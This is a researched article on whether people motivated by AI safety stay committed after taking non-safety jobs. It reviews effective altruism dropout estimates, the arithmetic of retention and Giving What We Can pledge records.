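# Whether people motivated by AI safety stay committed in non-safety jobs

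## What it means to stay committed in another job

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, including loss of human control over them. Many people in the field came to it through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers. The field has fewer jobs than people who want them. Someone can spend a year on courses, finish a research fellowship, apply for several safety jobs, get none, and go to work for a bank because they need the income.

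Each fellowship turns away hundreds of applicants, and sometimes thousands, before any training begins, according to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a guide for programme staff updated in September 2026. Some of those applicants were good enough, but there were too few places. Others could not get a visa or lived in the wrong country.

John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 for MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, and concluded that organisations have too few senior researchers to mentor the juniors now arriving. Even organisations with money to spend therefore wait for people who need almost no supervision. As a result, a capable, trained person can end up without a safety job, though the interviews don't show how many do.

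No published study appears to have followed people motivated by AI safety through five or ten years in non-safety jobs to see whether they still want to reduce AI risk. The available evidence comes from other groups: members of the EA community, people who pledged to donate, graduates of AI safety programmes, and subjects of experiments in other fields. Findings about these groups may not hold for someone who cares about AI safety but works as an engineer at a bank.

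People are safety-motivated if they have acted on a wish to reduce severe risks from AI, for example by training, applying for safety jobs or donating. Merely agreeing, when asked, that AI sounds worrying is not enough. A non-safety job is one where the assigned work is something other than reducing AI risk, wherever the job is.

### Four kinds of non-safety job

Many non-safety jobs are at AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a career-advice organisation with roots in EA, identifies a minority of roles there that target catastrophic risk: alignment research (getting AI systems to do what people intend), some governance work, policies for releasing models safely, and protecting models from theft. Nearly all other work, from building larger models to marketing them, mainly helps the company succeed and brings more powerful AI sooner.

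A safety-motivated person in one of those other roles is close to the decisions that matter, but may be adding to the danger they set out to reduce. They may also be well placed to move into safety work later, since Teichman found that the leading AI companies recruit their own engineers for many of the jobs that put safety research into their products.

Jobs in other industries, such as banking, games or logistics, may keep technical skills sharp, but AI risk rarely comes up unless the employee raises it. Academics often have some say over what they study next, so a machine learning lecturer who hasn't worked on safety for three years can return to it by choosing a new project, without changing employer.

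Another category is unrelated work, such as nursing or running a restaurant, where neither the skills nor the colleagues have much to do with AI. This category is smaller than it looks. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page of advice for people who want to influence how AI develops, argues that lawyers, teachers and financial professionals can shape how their fields adopt AI.

### What would count as staying committed

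The most obvious sign of commitment is doing safety research in spare time. One commenter on *Stop applying and get to work*, a post for people tired of rejections, estimates that most people can find four to eight hours a week for it alongside a job. That is roughly 200 to 400 hours a year, which is enough for a real project. But this is one person's guess, and it may not hold for people with heavy demands at home, such as a newborn.

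Donations take less time and leave a record, and advocacy needs no technical skill. PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt the race to more powerful AI, suggests answering government consultations on AI policy in its list *Take action*. It also suggests that people who work in AI raise the risks with managers and colleagues and hold a seminar on the subject at work.

That last suggestion overlaps with influencing the employer, where there is at least some sign of success. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI staff objected, publicly and privately, to the company's political activities, and that OpenAI responded with clarifications and commitments. On the same page, it cites two former employees, Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to influential work on AI elsewhere. But they had governance and policy posts at OpenAI, so their careers are little evidence of what an engineer on the billing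 system could do. In its guide to the AI companies, 80,000 Hours also warns that speaking up will often make no difference and could backfire, and that hoping to change a company's culture is a poor main reason for joining one.

Some people do nothing visible for years except keep their skills ready, then apply again. *Rejected from all the EA jobs you applied for*, a post for discouraged applicants, describes two people who came back. One, a communications specialist, spent three or four years in public and private sector jobs while volunteering and writing a blog about effective giving, and now leads communications at the School for Moral Ambition. The other had a doctorate in evolutionary psychology, retrained in data science, worked as an AI consultant for three years, and met a future boss at an EA conference. That meeting led to a research job at a think tank serving animal advocacy,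 and later to a job as research director.

These cases show that people can return, but very little else. The post includes them because they ended well, and neither person went into AI safety. It also describes many others who, after enough rejections, decided they could not have an impact through their careers and slowly disengaged.

During the years away, an outsider would have had trouble telling whether either of the two was still committed, and any single indicator can mislead in the same way. On a donation record, a donor who stops giving because she took a pay cut to do safety work looks the same as one who lost interest.

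People also disagree about which acts reduce AI risk. PauseAI tells people in AI not to work towards superintelligence and not to share ideas for making AI systems much faster. 80,000 Hours thinks avoiding such work is a reasonable rule of thumb, but that the good a role does can sometimes outweigh the harm from speeding up AI. Two people who are equally worried about AI could therefore each think the other has sold out. A better test of commitment is whether a person is still giving up time, money, standing at work or a better job offer to reduce AI risk as they understand it. Someone can be committed in this sense even if their efforts fail or do harm.

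By this standard, someone has dropped out only if they have been observed to stop both being involved with a community and working on its goals, whatever the reason. Someone who used to run a weekly reading group and now only donates once a year has reduced involvement, because they do clearly less than before but haven't stopped.

### An engineer stops coming to meetings

Ruth, an invented engineer, finished a safety fellowship, couldn't find a safety job, and joined a payments company. For two years she came to the monthly meeting of her local AI safety group, but she hasn't come since March. The organiser knows nothing else about her, and at least five explanations fit these facts.

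Ruth may have undergone value drift, a lasting drop in how much weight a person gives to a goal. She would still say that AI could be catastrophic if someone asked, but the thought no longer motivates her. She would turn down a safety job even if it were in the next building and paid the same salary.

Or it may be lifestyle drift, where the person still holds the goal but does less about it because of habits, spending or obligations. Ruth cares as much as she ever did. She would take the job next door if it paid enough, but the mortgage on the flat she bought rules out a pay cut. The flat is also at the far end of the train line, so the meeting is half over by the time she gets home.

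Perhaps Ruth reread the arguments, followed the new evidence, and changed her mind. She now thinks the danger is smaller than she had believed, or that nothing she could do would affect it. She wants to prevent great harm as much as before, but has concluded that it lies elsewhere. If she were offered the safety job, she would turn it down and could explain why.

She may instead have lost the opportunity or the capacity. Perhaps her visa ran out and she had to leave the country, she fell ill, or the volunteer project she was helping lost its funding. This differs from lifestyle drift in how much choice she had, and the boundary is not always clear. A mortgage counts as lifestyle drift and a serious illness does not, but caring for an ageing parent could be either.

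Finally, Ruth may only have lost contact with the group, perhaps because she found the meetings dull or her one friend there moved away. She still gives a tenth of her salary to safety research and spends her Sundays testing language models for deceptive behaviour. Her contribution to reducing AI risk hasn't shrunk, and she hasn't dropped out in the sense defined above. But if only the meeting organisers keep count, their records may well list her as a dropout.

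The organiser could learn a good deal by asking Ruth what would bring her back. A free evening and a smaller mortgage would help with lifestyle drift, but not if she has changed her beliefs. A better argument might change them back, but it wouldn't help someone who can't get a visa. If she is doing safety research on Sundays, she is still committed.

Her answers would still need care, because the explanations overlap and Ruth may be wrong about herself. A person who has stopped caring has a motive to decide that the risk was always overblown, since that is more comfortable to believe than "I lost interest". The order of events helps somewhat. A real change of mind is more plausible if she was reading sceptical arguments and debating them at the meetings in January than if she stopped coming in March and found the arguments in June. Even if Ruth has only lost contact today, she may hear of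 fewer openings, get out of the habit of thinking about AI, and be a case of value drift in three years' time.

### The objection to "value drift"

People in EA often use "value drift" for all of this, but some have fairly objected that the phrase is applied almost only to people who become less involved. Nobody says that a student's values drifted when she gave up a plan to get rich and decided to work on AI risk, although her values changed at least as much. "Drift" also suggests that the change wasn't deliberate. Using the word for someone who weighed the arguments and left treats a disagreement as a lapse, and it gives people who are still involved a reason not to examine their own doubts too closely.

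The label can also be self-fulfilling. If friends assume that a new parent no longer cares about the work, they stop passing on news of jobs and projects, and the parent contributes less.

In the discussion under *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?*, a commenter called kbog gives a decent reply based on regression to the mean. Someone prepared to build a career around AI risk is much more concerned about it than most people. If that person's priorities change randomly, they will most likely move closer to other people's, because there is much more room to move in that direction. Random changes in priorities among unusually committed people will therefore tend to be a loss for AI safety, even if nobody has behaved badly.

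The reply works only for averages, and only for change that has no direction. kbog distinguishes drift from the deliberate search for better values, and Ruth's reconsidered view of the evidence belongs with that search. An average also can't show which kind of change a particular person went through. The complaint about language therefore stands. "Value drift" is a useful name for the narrow case where a person has come to give a goal less weight, but "dropout" is more accurate when the only thing observed is that the person is absent.

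### The arithmetic of retention

Even a perfect count of the people who have dropped out can be misread. The retention rate is the share of a starting group still active after a stated time. The hazard is the chance that someone still active at the start of a period drops out during it. If 20% of a group drops out over five years, the retention rate is 80%. If the hazard h is the same every year, then (1 − h)⁵ = 0.8, so h is about 4.4% a year.

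Dividing a 20% loss by five years gives 4% a year, which is slightly too low because each year's losses come out of a smaller group than the year before. If the correct annual rate of 4.4% continued, 64% of the group would remain after ten years and 41% after twenty.

All of that assumes the chance of dropping out is the same every year and for everyone, but people differ. Among 100 safety-motivated people starting non-safety jobs, for example, half might have a 30% chance of dropping out in any year, perhaps because their interest was shallow to begin with, while the other half have a 2% chance. Each person's chance would stay the same from year to year.

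| Year | Left from the 30% half | Left from the 2% half | Total left | Lost during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 100 | |
| 1 | 35.0 | 49.0 | 84.0 | 16.0% |
| 2 | 24.5 | 48.0 | 72.5 | 13.7% |
| 3 | 17.2 | 47.1 | 64.2 | 11.5% |
| 4 | 12.0 | 46.1 | 58.1 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 8.4 | 45.2 | 53.6 | 7.8% |
| 6 | 5.9 | 44.3 | 50.2 | 6.4% |

In the first year the group loses 15 people from one half and 1 from the other, or 16% in total. By the sixth year the annual loss falls to about 6%. It falls because the people likely to leave do so early, and those who remain are mostly the ones who were always going to stay. Nobody in the example becomes more committed, although the falling rate makes it look that way.

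Of 100 people, 54 are left after five years, and the group doesn't shrink to 42 until year ten. Someone who saw only the first year and assumed losses would stay at 16% a year would predict 42 left after five years. A researcher who applied the 6.4% loss measured in year six to newcomers would greatly overestimate how many stay, expecting 72 of every 100 to last five years.

The same pattern can make an ineffective programme look effective. If the local group in this example starts a mentoring scheme at the end of year two, when annual losses are 14%, those losses will have more than halved four years later. The organisers would naturally credit the mentoring, even though it had no effect.

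Comparisons between jobs have a related problem, the selection effect, which is a difference between groups that existed before the job or programme. If people in safety jobs stay committed longer than people at banks, the safety jobs may be sustaining their commitment, but safety employers may also have picked the most committed applicants.

The rate at which people leave a group could fall over the years because members become more committed, because the less committed leave early, or both. You can't separate these two effects using yearly totals. To do that, a study would have to record how committed each person was at the start and then follow everyone individually, including those who stop coming to meetings.

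## Dropout estimates from the effective altruism community

The closest thing to that study is a set of estimates by EA community members of how many people leave the community. The estimates range from nobody in six years to 84% in two years, mostly because the members counted different groups of people and used different signs of leaving. Those groups included people working on many causes, including AI risk, and the estimates aren't broken down by cause.

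### Counting people by name

The best-known early estimate comes from Joey Savoie's *Empirical data on value drift* (2018), which looks back at 38 acquaintances from Savoie's first year in EA, about five years earlier. Savoie included only people who had called themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had acted on it, such as by working for an EA organisation, running a local group or taking the Giving What We Can pledge to donate 10% of their income. Savoie also had to have stayed close enough to them to know what had become of them.

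Savoie sorted these people by how much of their life EA took up, using donation levels as labels. The "50% donors" included anyone who worked long hours for an EA organisation and made most big decisions around it, whatever they gave. For the "10% donors", EA was one consideration among several. Switching causes didn't count as a change. After five years, 9 of the 16 "50% donors" and 8 of the 22 "10% donors" were still at about the same level, and nobody had moved up.

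By those counts, 44% of the first group and 64% of the second had slipped. Savoie summarizes the rates as about 30% and 60%, but the 30% doesn't match the counts.

The post's "roughly 50%" includes people who reduced their involvement without leaving. When a commenter asked about this, Savoie took a quick look and thought that about three quarters of those who fell out of the top group had moved to the 10% group. That means about 5 of the 7 had reduced their involvement and about 2 of the original 16 had dropped out. Savoie gave no such breakdown for the 14 who fell below the 10% level, so the number of complete dropouts could be anything from 2 to 16 of the 38, or 5% to 42%.

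Savoie thought the list probably understated the losses, because people tend to befriend dedicated people and lose touch with those who leave. The list is also very short, and the gap between 7 of 16 and 14 of 22 could easily be chance, so it's weak evidence that more dedicated people stay longer.

A commenter on the same post used a sample that didn't depend on friendship. It was the 17 people who made up the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the community, in 2011. From public information, the commenter judged that about 75% were still highly dedicated six and a half years later. The other quarter seem to be four people whom the commenter had marked only as "unknown". One of those four was working at CEA again by January 2022, and one person judged dedicated had stopped really identifying with effective altruism by 2020. With only 17 people, each mistake of this kind changes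 the estimate by six percentage points.

Another commenter found the 25% loss more alarming than Savoie's figures because a founding team should be the best case for retention. Michelle Hutchinson, who was one of the 17, replied that they had all been students and volunteers, and that qualifying for the list had taken about five hours a week for about a year. If so, they were more like keen members of a university group than founders.

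In *More empirical data on 'value drift'* (2020), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours used the attendance sheet from a 2014 CEA weekend retreat, which listed 69 people. Six years after the retreat, he and several colleagues judged who was still involved, first from memory and then, for doubtful cases, by checking their own records. They counted someone as still involved if that person was doing at least as much as keeping the 10% pledge.

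About 10 of the 69 had dropped out, or 14%. The losses were very uneven:

- None of the 14 people listed as staff had dropped out, and 12 of them were working at EA organisations.
- One of the 24 speakers had dropped out, and 20 were working at EA organisations.
- Among everyone except the speakers, 20% had dropped out.

If we also exclude the staff, and the two lists don't overlap, about 9 of the remaining 31 people (29%) had left. These 31 were the volunteers and newcomers. They probably resemble safety-motivated people without safety jobs much more than the speakers do, although Todd doesn't report what jobs they held.

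None of the 14 staff dropped out, but this is weaker evidence of commitment than it looks. If each had a 19% chance of dropping out within six years, about one in twenty groups of that size would still have no dropouts.

Todd's 14% also isn't comparable to Savoie's 44% and 64%, because Savoie measured whether people had kept to their own earlier level of involvement, while Todd measured whether they were still above a fixed and fairly low threshold. Someone who abandoned a planned EA career but kept donating a tenth of their income could count as retained under Todd's measure. Todd says that more than 14% had reduced their involvement in this way but didn't count them as dropouts.

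Todd also looked at some smaller groups. About 14% of the early staff of another EA organisation had dropped out in about six years. None of the roughly 27 people whose career changes 80,000 Hours considered its greatest successes had dropped out, but on average only two years had passed. Todd concedes that people seldom quit in the first couple of years after changing jobs.

### Matching records

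The EA Survey, a regular questionnaire open to anyone in the community, reaches far more people than hand counts, which include only those somebody remembers. In *EA Survey 2018*, Peter Wildeford tried to estimate a retention rate from it using two methods. One gave about 60% after four to five years and the other about 16%.

The first method compares cohort sizes. Anyone who took the 2014 survey must have joined EA by then, so the people in the 2018 survey who say they joined in 2014 or earlier should be what remains of that older community. About 1,500 people took the 2014 survey, and 885 people in the 2018 survey gave a joining date of 2014 or earlier, which is 59% as many.

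But the 885 needn't be the same people. Suppose EA had 3,000 members in 2014 and half of them filled in the survey. If 1,500 members had left by 2018 and 59% of the other 1,500 answered the new survey, the count would be 885. It would be the same if 600 had left and about 37% of the remaining 2,400 answered. True retention is 50% in the first case and 80% in the second, but the method gives 59% for both. The estimate is accurate only if members are as likely to answer in the later year as in the earlier one.

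Wildeford worried mainly about early joiners who skipped the first survey and answered a later one, since they offset the people who quit and make retention look too high. Underestimating retention seems about as likely, because some people who are still involved will get tired of answering the same questionnaire every year.

The second method follows individuals by email address, which respondents can choose to give. Of those who identified with EA and gave an address in 2015, 16% gave the same address in 2017 and 15% did in 2018. Wildeford concludes that retention was about 16% after four to five years, but these surveys came only two and three years after 2015. People counted as retained only if they were still involved, noticed the survey, filled it in, and gave the same address as before. A keen student who lost a university address after graduating would not be counted.

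Most of the missing 84% probably hadn't left. Of the people who gave an address in 2017, only 27% matched one year later. If the other 73% had quit, and people kept quitting at that rate, 2% would remain after three years. But 15% of the 2015 group still matched after three years.

The 2015 group's match rate also hardly changed between its second and third years, going from 16% in 2017 to 15% in 2018. If an active member was equally likely to reappear with the same address in both years, that likelihood cancels out when 15 is divided by 16, which gives retention of about 94% from 2017 to 2018. This estimate is rough, since rounding alone could put it anywhere from 88% to 100%, but it is still far from 27%.

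Ben West, then at CEA, was able to check how many people automatic matching misses. West (2021), in *Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics*, started with people who had attended an online conference or read the EA Forum in 2020, and searched for them in later records of events, Forum reading, donations, online programmes and survey responses. Depending on the group, between 50% and 70% reappeared:

| Group in 2020 | People | Found again |
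|---|---|---|
| All conference attendees | 1,091 | 56% |
| Attendees who reported significant action, such as taking the pledge | 568 | 58% |
| Attendees who reported working for an EA organisation | 129 | 70% |
| Logged-in Forum readers | 2,347 | 68% |

The computer had not found 39 of the 129 people who reported working for EA organisations, so West looked them up on LinkedIn and their employers' websites. At least 29 of these apparent dropouts were still involved in EA: 16 had the same job, five had moved to another job that West considered EA work, and West knew that eight others were still involved. Of the remaining ten, three had only ever been volunteers, one couldn't be traced, and six seemed to have left.

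Six of the 129 people (4.7%) had dropped out, so retention over roughly a year was 95.3%, compared with 70% in the automatic search. Nobody did the same check on the other groups, where job titles would less often have shown whether someone had stayed.

West also calculated how many people CEA would have to track to detect a doubling of the annual dropout rate from 5% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, CEA would need 185 people, more than the 129 in the hand-checked group. CEA started looking for other measures.

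Even 185 assumes that the 95% is known exactly. A study comparing two groups, such as safety-motivated people in safety jobs and those at banks, would have to estimate both rates. By the standard formula, it would need about 435 people in each group to detect the same difference over one year. Following people for longer would help, because more of them would have time to drop out.

### Todd's four levels of engagement

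Todd reviewed the evidence available in 2020, including Savoie's list and the EA Survey, and then gave personal estimates of dropout at four levels of engagement. The first two columns below are Todd's. The third spreads each loss evenly over five years, and the last applies Todd's guess that the loss in years five to ten would be 50–75% of the loss in the first five.

| Level of engagement | Lost over five years | Average loss per year | Left after ten years |
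|---|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged and enthusiastic, with close ties in EA (about 500 people) | 10% | 2.1% | 83–86% |
| Among the 2,000 or so most engaged | 20% | 4.4% | 68–72% |
| Enthusiastic, but not necessarily with close ties | 30% | 6.9% | 54–60% |
| Taken the 10% pledge, little other involvement | 40% | 9.7% | 42–48% |

Todd calls these estimates "not especially robust" and makes them conditional on EA continuing in roughly its current form. It is also somewhat unclear what they measure, because Todd introduces them as estimates of decreasing involvement but calls them dropout rates a few lines later. Later writers, including West, have used them as dropout rates. If Todd's first description is right, complete dropout should be lower than the table suggests.

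For the most engaged people, Todd extended the guesses over a whole career: 10% lost in the first five years, 7% in the next five and 15% over the following twenty. That leaves roughly a 70% chance of staying to the end. Todd first put the expected length of involvement at about 20 years. A commenter, Larks, redid the sum by treating each leaver as going halfway through their period and everyone else as staying for a 40-year career:

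0.10 × 2.5 + 0.07 × 7.5 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.68 × 40 ≈ 31 years

Todd accepted the correction. The result depends heavily on the 15% figure, which isn't based on any data because EA was too young for anyone to have been involved that long.

Another commenter, Matt Lerner, pooled the five-year dropout rates from Todd's samples of known size and got an average of about 23%, with a 90% interval of 5% to 41%. Todd objected that the samples covered very different kinds of people and shouldn't be combined. Lerner replied that the technique, a random-effects meta-analysis, is designed for that situation. It assumes that each group has its own true dropout rate and estimates both the average of those rates and how widely they vary.

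That answers the statistical objection, though Lerner agreed it had been sloppy to describe 23% as the true rate. When Lerner added engagement to the model, high engagement was associated with a dropout rate 21 percentage points lower. A different version of the model put the difference at 31 points, with dropout rates of 7% for highly engaged people and 38% for the rest. The difference varies this much between models because it is estimated from very few data points.

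Lerner also concluded that dropout would almost certainly be below 40% at any level of engagement, at least within the range of groups Todd had collected. This seems too confident. Comparing cohorts in the EA Survey gave a 40% loss after only four years, and up to 64% of Savoie's less dedicated group may have left. More importantly, these groups consist of retreat guests, CEA volunteers and survey respondents. They include so few people motivated by AI safety in non-safety jobs that we can't use them to estimate how many of those people drop out.

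West's hand count is close to Todd's estimate but too small to confirm it. A 20% loss over five years means keeping 95.6% of people each year, and West found 95.3%. But West's figure is based on only 6 dropouts among 129 people, so a standard 95% interval for the dropout rate runs from about 2% to 10% a year. If those rates continued for five years, between 10% and 40% would be gone, which covers Todd's whole range, from the most engaged people to the pledgers who do little else.

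In January 2022 Todd still knew of no better data on community dropout. Savoie and Todd had both warned that EA hadn't yet been through a major scandal. All of these counts were finished before FTX, a crypto exchange and major source of EA funding, collapsed in November 2022.

### Asking people whether they will stay

More recent surveys have asked people whether they expect to stay involved. In *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023), 84.1% of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years, 10.9% put the chances at about even and 5.1% thought it unlikely. The 2024 survey asked the same question, on the assumption that the community would still exist in roughly its current form, and the figures were 85.9%, 9.4% and 4.7%. No EA Survey results on retention from 2025 or 2026 appear to have been published.

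Only people still in the community can answer a question like this, so the share who expect to stay can rise just because people with doubts have left. Sleegers and Moss make a similar point about their own figures. They expect the figures to be too optimistic and suggest using them as an early warning of problems.

People are also poor judges of how long they will stay committed. Savoie talked to many of the contacts who had drifted and found that most had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic for the long term. At that time, they would presumably have answered "likely" to the survey question.

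The surveys allow a rough check on whether people who worry about AI are unusually likely to stay in EA. In 2022, respondents who ranked long-term causes, including AI risk, above near-term ones such as global poverty were more likely to expect to stay. The correlation was 0.29, so this preference accounted for about 8% of the variation in people's answers. In the 2024 analysis of AI risk alone, expectations of staying hardly changed with the priority people gave it. The two measures differ, but neither gives much reason to expect people motivated by AI safety to stay in EA longer than other members.

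Growth figures don't show how many people dropped out. *Building sustainable momentum*, by CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, reports that the number of people engaging with CEA's programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, after moderate falls in 2023 and 2024. But a programme that starts with 100 people, loses 40 and recruits 65 also grows by 25%.

### Comparisons with other movements

Losing 20% or 40% of a group in five years may be bad, or it may be normal for any cause that attracts young people. West spent a day in early 2021 looking for comparable figures and guessed, in *Retention in EA—Part III*, that EA was slightly above average at keeping its highly engaged members. West was not very happy with any of the comparisons, and each changes a great deal depending on how one handles the data.

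The first comparison was with teenagers in the youth ministries of large, conservative Southern Baptist churches in the United States. Of those who had been most engaged, 42% no longer described themselves as highly involved when a researcher surveyed them at ages 18 to 27. West calculated that a constant loss of 14.5% a year, or 54% over five years, would produce that figure. The five-year rate is far higher than the 20% that Todd estimated for highly engaged EA members.

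A commenter pointed out that someone can stop being highly involved without leaving. Only 8% of the same group had fallen below moderate involvement, which roughly meant going to church once a month. Applying West's calculation to that 8% gives a five-year loss of about 10%, as low as Todd's estimate for the most committed people in EA. The church could therefore be much worse than EA at keeping people or slightly better, depending on whether one counts reduced involvement or dropout.

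West answered that the researcher had found the participants through church mailing lists and Facebook groups, so the 8% figure comes from people who were still willing to answer a survey from their church. The true loss must be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

A mistake is still visible in the post's comparison with vegetarians. West used an estimate from Animal Charity Evaluators that the average vegetarian remains one for 3.9 to 7.2 years. If the chance of giving up is the same every year, it equals one divided by the average duration, or 14% to 26% a year, which comes to 53% to 77% over five years.

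West at first entered the annual rates for vegetarians as five-year rates. After a commenter noticed, West corrected the text but not the summary, where the table still gives 14–26% and EA's retention is still described as similar to that of vegetarians or slightly worse. On the corrected figures EA does better, even if the right comparison is Todd's 40% for otherwise uninvolved pledgers. The gap may be even wider. Another commenter observed that the average probably combines many people who give up quickly with a few who last for decades, in which case more than 53–77% of vegetarians would have stopped within five years.

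West's last comparison was with Freedom Summer, a 1964 civil rights campaign. Its volunteers, mostly students, faced severe violence, and several were murdered. A follow-up study about 20 years later found that 48% of the volunteers were active in some social movement, compared with 33% of the "no-shows", who had applied but withdrawn before the campaign began.

Converting these results into five-year dropout rates takes implausible assumptions, so West's summary range of 15–51% is unreliable. For instance, 90% of volunteers were active in civil rights at some point in the five years after the campaign. West treated this as 90% retention each year, which turns a five-year loss of 10% into one of 41%.

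The raw numbers are more useful, because the no-shows are the closest group here to people who wanted to join a cause full-time and didn't. A third of them were active in some movement two decades later, though not necessarily without a break. But unlike rejected applicants for safety jobs, they had pulled out themselves. An earlier study of the same campaign found that those who went had belonged to more organisations than the no-shows, had done more civil rights work beforehand and had stronger ties to other participants. Taking part may have made some difference to later activism, but at least part of the 15-point gap is probably a selection effect.

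More recent research on activists mostly examines why people leave rather than how many do. Aron (2026), in *Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?*, reports interviews with 18 climate activists who had stayed engaged and 17 who hadn't. Those who stayed were more likely to believe that their group could make a difference. The near-even split isn't an estimate of the dropout rate, because the study was designed to compare the two groups. It's also hard to know whether people lost faith in their group before they left or came to explain their leaving that way afterwards.

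### People the movement doesn't employ

The lowest dropout rates in EA come from people who work for EA organisations. Twelve of Todd's 14 retreat staff and 20 of the 24 speakers had such jobs, and West's 95.3% retention rate covers only people who said they did. For these people, keeping the job is the evidence of retention, so someone who no longer cares about EA's goals but stays for other reasons, such as the salary, counts as retained.

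Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours said in reply to a comment that none of Todd's samples would count someone as a dropout for taking a different job to do good, unless the plan seemed badly misguided. But applying that rule requires knowing why the person took the job. West was able to settle 21 of the 39 doubtful cases by finding that the person had a current EA job. A search for Ruth, the engineer who stopped coming to meetings, would show only that she still works for a payments company.

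People who work for EA organisations also differ from Ruth in ways that probably affect how long they stay committed. Their employers chose them partly for their commitment, and they work with colleagues who share it, which Todd thought was the most important factor. The 10% and 20% estimates are therefore a poor guide to her chance of dropping out. The retreat guests who were neither staff nor speakers are more like her, and perhaps 29% of them dropped out in six years. The groups for which Todd estimated 30% and 40% are also more like her. But the retreat figure comes from about 31 people, and Todd's figures are one person's guesses.

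Even those figures may be too low for people who wanted a safety job and couldn't get one. For *Retention in EA*, West (2021) interviewed about 20 people, mostly organisers of local groups, about why members leave. The most common answer, given by 11 of them, was that people can't find a way to contribute. Seven mentioned a major life event, and five burnout or mental health.

These estimates were organisers' impressions of other people. A commenter wondered whether some of the "leavers" had gone to do useful work outside EA organisations. West wouldn't have counted that as leaving, but thought some people had left because they weren't suited to a short list of recommended careers and assumed there was no place for them. Someone rejected from safety fellowships could easily assume the same.

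But people can leave EA and still try to reduce AI risk. A commenter on Todd's post, MichaelA, suggested that as AI safety became more mainstream, people would need EA less because they could find colleagues and employers elsewhere. Leaving for that reason might not count as dropping out. Another commenter, CarolineJ, knew someone who had left EA because they strongly disagreed with its approach to AI safety, such as encouraging people to work for an organisation developing artificial general intelligence.

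## Donation pledges as a record of lasting commitment

People can keep a donation pledge without working for the movement. Ruth can give away a tenth of her salary from the payments company as easily as she could from a safety institute. If she reports her gifts, she also leaves a record every year, whether or not she goes to meetings.

Giving What We Can, an organisation that promotes giving to effective charities, has records of donation pledges going back to 2009. Its 10% Pledge is a lifelong but not legally binding promise to give at least a tenth of one's income to highly effective charities. About 9,700 people had taken it by the end of 2024. The Trial Pledge lasts for a fixed period, and some people take several in a row, promising a larger share of their income each time.

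These records can show how long people keep a costly promise that nobody enforces, but they are only indirect evidence about commitment to AI safety. Eligible charities include some working on global health, so someone who switches from funding AI safety research to buying malaria nets has still kept the pledge. The yearly figures also don't separate pledgers by job.

### From 5% a year to 70% in five years

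In the mid-2010s, Giving What We Can estimated that it lost 4.8% of its members a year, including 1.7% who left and 3.1% who fell out of contact and had presumably stopped giving. At that rate, 78% of members would remain after five years.

A member counted as silent only if they had gone two years without reporting a donation or answering an email, the staff didn't know them personally, and they weren't in the organisation's Facebook group. Someone who had stopped giving but still belonged to the group didn't count as a loss.

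Giving What We Can's *Giving Review 2014* instead counted how many people had kept their pledge. Of the 386 who had joined before 2014, 157 (41%) were known to have kept it, 43 hadn't, and 186 hadn't supplied figures for their income and donations. If everyone who supplied no figures had also kept it, the share would be 89%. The low attrition estimate depended on assuming that most people with missing data were still giving.

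Giving What We Can's *2020–2022 impact evaluation* (2023) was more encouraging. Average recorded giving per pledger stayed level or rose slightly as pledges got older, even with pledgers who recorded no donations counted as zero. The staff had expected a decline.

But the average amount given per pledger can rise while the number of donors falls. The 97 people who pledged in 2012 are an extreme example in the yearly data that Giving What We Can later published. In their second year, 58 of them recorded a donation, and the average across all 97 was about $10,700. In their tenth year only 41 did, but the average was $77,500, presumably because of a few very large gifts. Two years later the average was $6,500.

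*Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) splits the average donation per pledger into the share of pledgers who recorded any donation in a given year and the amount those people gave. The amount was fairly stable among recent pledgers, at about $8,500 a year, but the share who recorded any donation fell quickly.

| Completed years since pledging | 2014 pledgers (394) | 2016 pledgers (960) | 2018 pledgers (605) | 2020 pledgers (1,018) | Whitfield's fitted curve |
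|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 48% | 58% | 71% | 59% |
| 1 | 42% | 35% | 41% | 51% | 44% |
| 2 | 36% | 34% | 34% | 42% | 36% |
| 3 | 33% | 33% | 31% | 37% | 32% |
| 4 | 31% | 31% | 26% | | 30% |
| 5 | 30% | 30% | 23% | | 29% |
| 7 | 29% | 27% | | | 28% |
| 9 | 26% | | | | 28% |

The last column comes from a curve that Whitfield fitted to everyone who pledged from 2013 to 2023:

P(t) = 27.8% + (59.4% − 27.8%) × 0.52ᵗ

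Here t is the number of completed years since pledging, and P(t) is the share of pledgers who record a donation during the following year. P(t) starts at 59.4% and falls towards 27.8%, with the gap between P(t) and 27.8% shrinking by 48% each year. Whitfield's estimate of the lifetime donations an average new pledger would record fell from about $136,000 in the previous evaluation to $88,000, mostly because of this change in method and the newer data behind it.

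About 41% of pledgers recorded no donations even in their first year, so they can't have lapsed from a habit of recorded giving, and reading the table as "70% lost after five years" is misleading in that respect. Many of them may have been students, since the median age of people who pledged between 2014 and 2016 was about 24. The number of pledgers who recorded any donations fell by about half between the first year and five years later. That is somewhat worse than Todd's guess that 40% of otherwise uninvolved pledgers would drop out over five years.

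The curve also shows only the group's total, so it doesn't reveal whether individuals missed a year and later gave again. Among the 36 people in the 2010 group, 8 recorded a donation in their first year and 23 in their third.

The fast early losses and the later slowdown match the earlier example of a mixed group.

 

However, the floor is doubtful, because every yearly group from 2013 to 2018 had already spent at least one year below 27.8%, and the 2018 group was down to 23% after five years. The number of 2016 pledgers recording a donation was still falling by about 5% a year between their fourth and eighth years. Late reports may raise the most recent figures a little, but nothing in the data shows that the losses stop.

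Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, published in June 2026, found that attrition was faster than previously estimated, but that people who stay give more over time. The expected lifetime total therefore remained at roughly $100,000 per pledger, including unrecorded gifts, though it came from fewer people.

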